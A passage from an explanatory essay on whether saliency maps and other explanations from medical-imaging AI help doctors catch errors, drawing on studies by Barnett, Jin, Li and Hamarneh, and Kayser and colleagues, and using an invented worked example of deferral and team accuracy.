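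4. It averages the highest scores for each prototype and uses the results to identify the type of margin.
5. It predicts malignancy from its scores for the margin types.

The doctor sees which part of the mass resembled which earlier case. This partly answers the neurosurgeon's complaint that a coloured map showed him which area influenced the result but not why. The model also uses the comparison to make its prediction, whereas Grad-CAM is applied to a network that has already been trained.

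Annotations proved essential for Barnett and colleagues. They first applied an existing prototype design that had worked well on photographs of birds, but it achieved high validation accuracy by using parts of the mammogram unrelated to the margin. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 of the 1,136 images, which came from 484 patients. The new training penalised a prototype for responding outside the marked area, or anywhere on an image with a different type of margin. Barnett and colleagues report that both performance and explanations improved, and that the model identified the type of margin as accurately as an ordinary network trained on the same data. That comparison did not cover malignancy, which matters more to the patient.

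The design makes a good match easier because each crop already centres on a mass. It also doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the same resemblance the doctor sees, since two patches may score as highly similar because both have spikes or because both came from the same machine. Editing the spikes out of the image and checking whether the score falls would help distinguish these explanations.

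Developers could build a similar model for lung nodules, since radiologists already describe the nodules' edges and density in standard terms. It would help doctors decide whether to biopsy a visible nodule. But a patient whose cancer is still years away would have no nodule to crop, and no one yet knows what the radiologist should mark on that patient's scan.

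## Whether matching maps help clinicians decide

Even if training a network's maps to match radiologists' annotations does little for its accuracy, hospitals might want matching maps because doctors could use them to catch errors. This works only if matching maps appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

The table shows invented results for a network that gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and for two methods of making maps for it.

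| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a matching map | 810 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Wrong answers with a matching map | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of all maps that match | 90% | 74% |
| Error rate when the map matches | 10% | 2.7% |
| Error rate when the map does not match | 10% | 31% |

Method A would score higher on a benchmark that measured only agreement, but its maps wouldn't help a doctor find the network's errors, because the network is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the map matches. Method B's maps match less often, but a doctor who rechecked only the 260 scans with mismatched maps would review 80 of the 100 errors.

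In practice, doctors have no annotation to compare the map with, only their own reading of the scan. If they have overlooked a nodule, a map that correctly highlights it will look like a mismatch, and they may reject the AI's correct answer.

### Whether agreement is higher when the network is right

Jin, Li and Hamarneh discuss their data, the best on this question, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* In two MRI tasks, grading brain tumours and classifying knee lesions, they found no significant difference in how closely the maps matched radiologists' annotations when the networks were right and when they were wrong. The tumour networks were right about 89% of the time and the knee networks about 70%. The result puts these mapping methods closer to Method A than to Method B.

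The tumour result could have missed a moderate difference, because five networks tested on 74 scans each would make only about 40 errors in total at that accuracy. The team found a modest correlation between agreement and prediction quality using a finer measure than right or wrong: the probability that the network assigned to the correct grade.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh also measured the link between agreement and misleading explanations. For each tumour scan, they took the share of the map's important pixels that lay inside the outlined tumour and subtracted the probability the network assigned to the correct grade. They counted the explanation as misleading if the difference was above 0.75. For example, a map with 90% of its important pixels inside the outline would count as misleading if the network assigned the correct grade a probability of 0.10, since the difference would be 0.80.

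Across the 16 methods, those with higher average agreement tended to produce a larger share of misleading explanations (rank correlation 0.84), though part of this correlation follows from how misleading explanations are defined. Five methods with similar and relatively high faithfulness scores showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a statistical test.

A hospital would have to repeat such tests for each network. Across the 12 methods the team used on both tasks, a method's average agreement on brain tumours correlated only moderately with its average agreement on knee lesions.

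### When a doctor and a network outperform both alone

Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove two theorems about a simple model of a doctor working with a network. The doctor sees the network's answer and its explanation map, and accepts the answer with a probability that depends on how convincing the map is. Otherwise, the doctor gives their own answer. Let $h$ be the doctor's accuracy alone, $m$ the network's accuracy and $t$ their accuracy together.

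The first theorem covers maps that are equally convincing for right and wrong answers. If the doctor accepts a share $b$ of the answers, then

$$t = bm + (1-b)h$$

The team's accuracy is a weighted average of the doctor's and the network's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time uses Method A and accepts the network's answer whenever the map matches. The team is right on 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 89% of scans. That is better than the doctor alone but worse than the network alone, which is right on 90%.

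The example also shows how a reader study could mislead. A study comparing this doctor's accuracy before and after the hospital installed the network and its maps would find a gain of nine percentage points, although the maps carried no information about errors. The doctor improved by deferring to a more accurate network, and a map that persuaded them to defer more often would raise their accuracy further. To find out whether a map helps doctors recognise errors, a study has to report results for right and wrong advice separately. It should also compare the assisted doctor with the network alone.

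The second theorem gives the conditions under which the team can outperform both. Let $a_r$ be the share of right answers that the doctor accepts and $a_w$ the share of wrong answers. In this model, the team's accuracy works out as

$$t = h + m(1-h)\,a_r - h(1-m)\,a_w$$

The second term is the gain from accepting right answers on scans that the doctor would have misread. The third is the loss from accepting wrong answers on scans that the doctor would have read correctly. If the doctor is at least as accurate as the network, the team outperforms both when

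$$a_r > \frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,a_w$$

If the network is more accurate, the requirement is stricter:

$$a_r > \frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,a_w + \frac{m-h}{m(1-h)}$$

With Method B, the doctor accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the doctor's own accuracy is 80%, the second condition requires $a_r$ to be above 0.64. Method B meets it, and the team is right on 92.8% of scans. If the doctor's accuracy is 60%, the threshold rises to 0.87 and Method B doesn't meet it. The team is then right on 87.6% of scans, so patients would do better if the doctor accepted every answer. The same map can therefore make the team more accurate than the network alone with one doctor but not with another. The conditions are easiest to meet when the doctor and the network are about equally accurate.

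Jin, Li and Hamarneh ran simulations that agreed with both theorems, but the simulations share the theorems' assumptions. One assumption is that a doctor is as likely to be right on the scans the network gets wrong as on the others. But scans that are difficult for the network are often difficult for doctors too. Suppose the doctor with an accuracy of 80% is right on only half of the scans the network gets wrong, and on 83% of the rest. With Method B, the team's accuracy then drops from 92.8% to 91.0%, which is barely better than the network alone.

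The model also assumes that the doctor decides whether to accept an answer based only on the map. A real doctor can reject an answer because the scan plainly contradicts it, as the radiologists in the MASAI trial presumably did when they overruled the program's flags. The first theorem therefore shows only that maps which are equally convincing for right and wrong answers can't be the reason doctors outperform a network. Doctors might still outperform it without informative maps.

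### How neurosurgeons responded to maps they found convincing

Whether matching maps affect doctors' decisions is a separate question from whether they should. Evidence on the first question comes from Jin, Li and Hamarneh, who reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The doctors first graded each tumour as high or low. After seeing the network's grade and a heatmap, they rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement, then made a final decision.

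Doctors gave the maps an average rating of 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the network and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. Adjusted for scan difficulty, the estimated rate of agreement with the network was 94% when doctors rated the map above 5 and 77% otherwise.

The researchers interpret the 17-point difference as an effect of convincing maps, but agreement could partly explain why doctors found the maps convincing. A doctor who had already reached the same grade as the network may have judged its map more generously. With only two possible grades, many doctors would also have agreed with the network without being influenced by it. A better test would compare only the scans on which the doctor's first grade differed from the network's, because a change of mind there would show that the doctor had accepted the network's advice.

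If the effect is real, doctors would accept answers more readily when the map matched the radiologists' annotations. That is a problem because, in the tumour networks discussed earlier, a match was little or no sign that the answer was right.

### An experiment that varied both the advice and the explanation

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested directly what happens when good explanations accompany bad advice and the reverse. Their 85 participants were mainly medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The experiment worked as follows:

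1. Each participant read 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. The blocks offered the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both.
2. Each X-ray came with some information about the patient and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia. The participant answered that the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present.
3. The researchers chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.
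4. Three radiologists had rated, from 1 to 7, how far the information in each explanation was clinically correct. The researchers divided the explanations into a better and a worse half.

Participants believed each block used a different AI system, but one classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers randomised the order of the blocks and promised double pay to the most accurate 20% of participants.

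The radiologists' ratings are close to a measure of agreement, because they reflect how well the explanation's content matches what an expert sees in the image. An explanation could score well even when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw them were more likely to accept the error.

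Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Kayser and colleagues did find differences when they separated the cases in which the explanation's quality matched the advice's correctness (good explanations of right suggestions and poor explanations of wrong ones) from the rest.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
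| Quality fitted the advice | Map and text, against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Quality fitted the advice | Map and text, against map alone | +4.5 |
| Quality fitted the advice | Map and text, against text alone | +7.1 |
| Suggestion wrong | Text alone, against map alone | −6.2 |
| Suggestion wrong | Text alone, against map and text | −7.3 |

When the quality did not fit, accuracy with maps alone fell by 4.9 points. The first two rows imply that even in the favourable cases, accuracy was only about two points higher with a map alone than with no explanation. Under these conditions, a hospital would have little reason to add a map to the AI's suggestion unless it knew that good maps mostly accompanied right answers.

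Adding text to the map helped more, perhaps because the text named the finding, while the map only showed where it was. But text alone was risky. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its written explanation was in the better half of explanations, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

The experiment supports the basic requirement in the invented example, since good explanations improved decisions about right suggestions and worsened decisions about wrong ones. It can't show how often real maps meet the requirement, because the researchers selected cases to cover the whole range of ratings. Explanations of wrong suggestions received much lower ratings overall, but the radiologists who rated them also judged whether the suggestions were right. Someone who knows that a patient doesn't have pneumonia will naturally be harder on a map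 that supposedly shows where it is, and a doctor using the system doesn't have that knowledge.

Specialist radiologists might resist misleading explanations better than these participants did. Doctors using a product that was right more than 70% of the time might resist them less well, if they got used to accepting its suggestions without checking. Several of the differences were only just significant at the 5% level, so another study should replicate them before anyone relies on their exact size.

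### Trust, accuracy and speed

Maps can improve one of trust, accuracy and speed while worsening another, though studies often treat the three as one benefit. Trust is the easiest to measure, since researchers only have to ask, but it was the least reliable guide in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Participants ranked the AI with written explanations highest and the one with maps lowest, slightly below the AI with no explanation. They also thought the AI with maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. Yet of the types of explanation, text alone led them to accept the most errors.

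A hospital that chose between explanations by surveying its doctors could therefore pick the one most likely to mislead them. Doctors need to trust the network more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and an overall trust rating can't show whether they do. Kayser and colleagues note that few studies had examined how useful explanations are in clinical tasks.

Two studies from 2023 had mixed results on accuracy. Gaube and colleagues found that visual explanations improved diagnosis by physicians who were not experts in the task. Tang and colleagues tested AI tools for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays and found that maps of the nodules' location did not improve performance. The second study is closer to the lung-screening case, where one would most expect a map of the nodule to help.

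Participants also took longer when they had an explanation. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on each X-ray without one, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. For a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays in a day, a map would add about six minutes. Fewer errors might justify the extra time, but the maps by themselves did not reduce errors overall.

The task may have hidden one way in which maps save time, because participants judged a single finding that the AI had already named and didn't have to search the image. On a CT scan with hundreds of slices, a mark on the right slice might save a radiologist several minutes, although locating findings is a detector's job. Researchers are still studying whether maps save time. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) set out to examine efficiency, diagnostic accuracy and users'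 perceptions among ophthalmologists.

### Faithful maps that highlight something other than the lesion

The sharpest disagreement is over a map that correctly shows that the network used something other than the lesion. *Fool Me Once?* can't settle it, because Kayser and colleagues rated whether explanations were clinically correct and explicitly did not rate whether they were faithful. When a correct suggestion came with a poorly rated map, neither the participants nor readers of the results could tell whether the map was faithful.

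Two of the Sybil cases show why the difference matters. In the benign case, a faithful map would have highlighted the ECG electrodes, and a doctor who saw it could have discounted the score. In the patient with cancer whose high score didn't depend on the nodules, a faithful map would have missed them too, but the doctor should have taken the score seriously if it rested on smoking damage. A doctor who had learned to distrust every map that missed the nodule would have been right about the first patient but wrong about the second.

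An experiment could test whether doctors can tell such cases apart. Researchers would start with scans for which interventions had already shown what the network used. They would randomly assign doctors to see the risk score alone, the score with a faithful map, or the score with a map that always highlighted the nodule. Each doctor would estimate the patient's risk before and after seeing the score.

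The researchers would have to check, over many patients, whether the doctors' revised risk estimates separated those who developed cancer from those who did not. They couldn't just count right and wrong answers, as Jin, Li and Hamarneh do in their theorems. A six-year risk of 30% isn't wrong if the patient stays healthy, because we should expect 70 of every 100 such patients to do so.

If faithful maps improved the estimates for both kinds of patient, supporters of faithfulness would have the practical evidence they lack. If doctors lowered their estimates whenever the map missed the nodule, faithful maps would protect patients with electrodes but harm patients with damaged lungs. The researchers could also show some of the doctors a written label, such as "ECG electrode" or "emphysema". Combining maps with text had an advantage in the chest X-ray experiment, which gives some reason to expect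 that a label would help, provided someone had checked that the network was responding to the feature it named.
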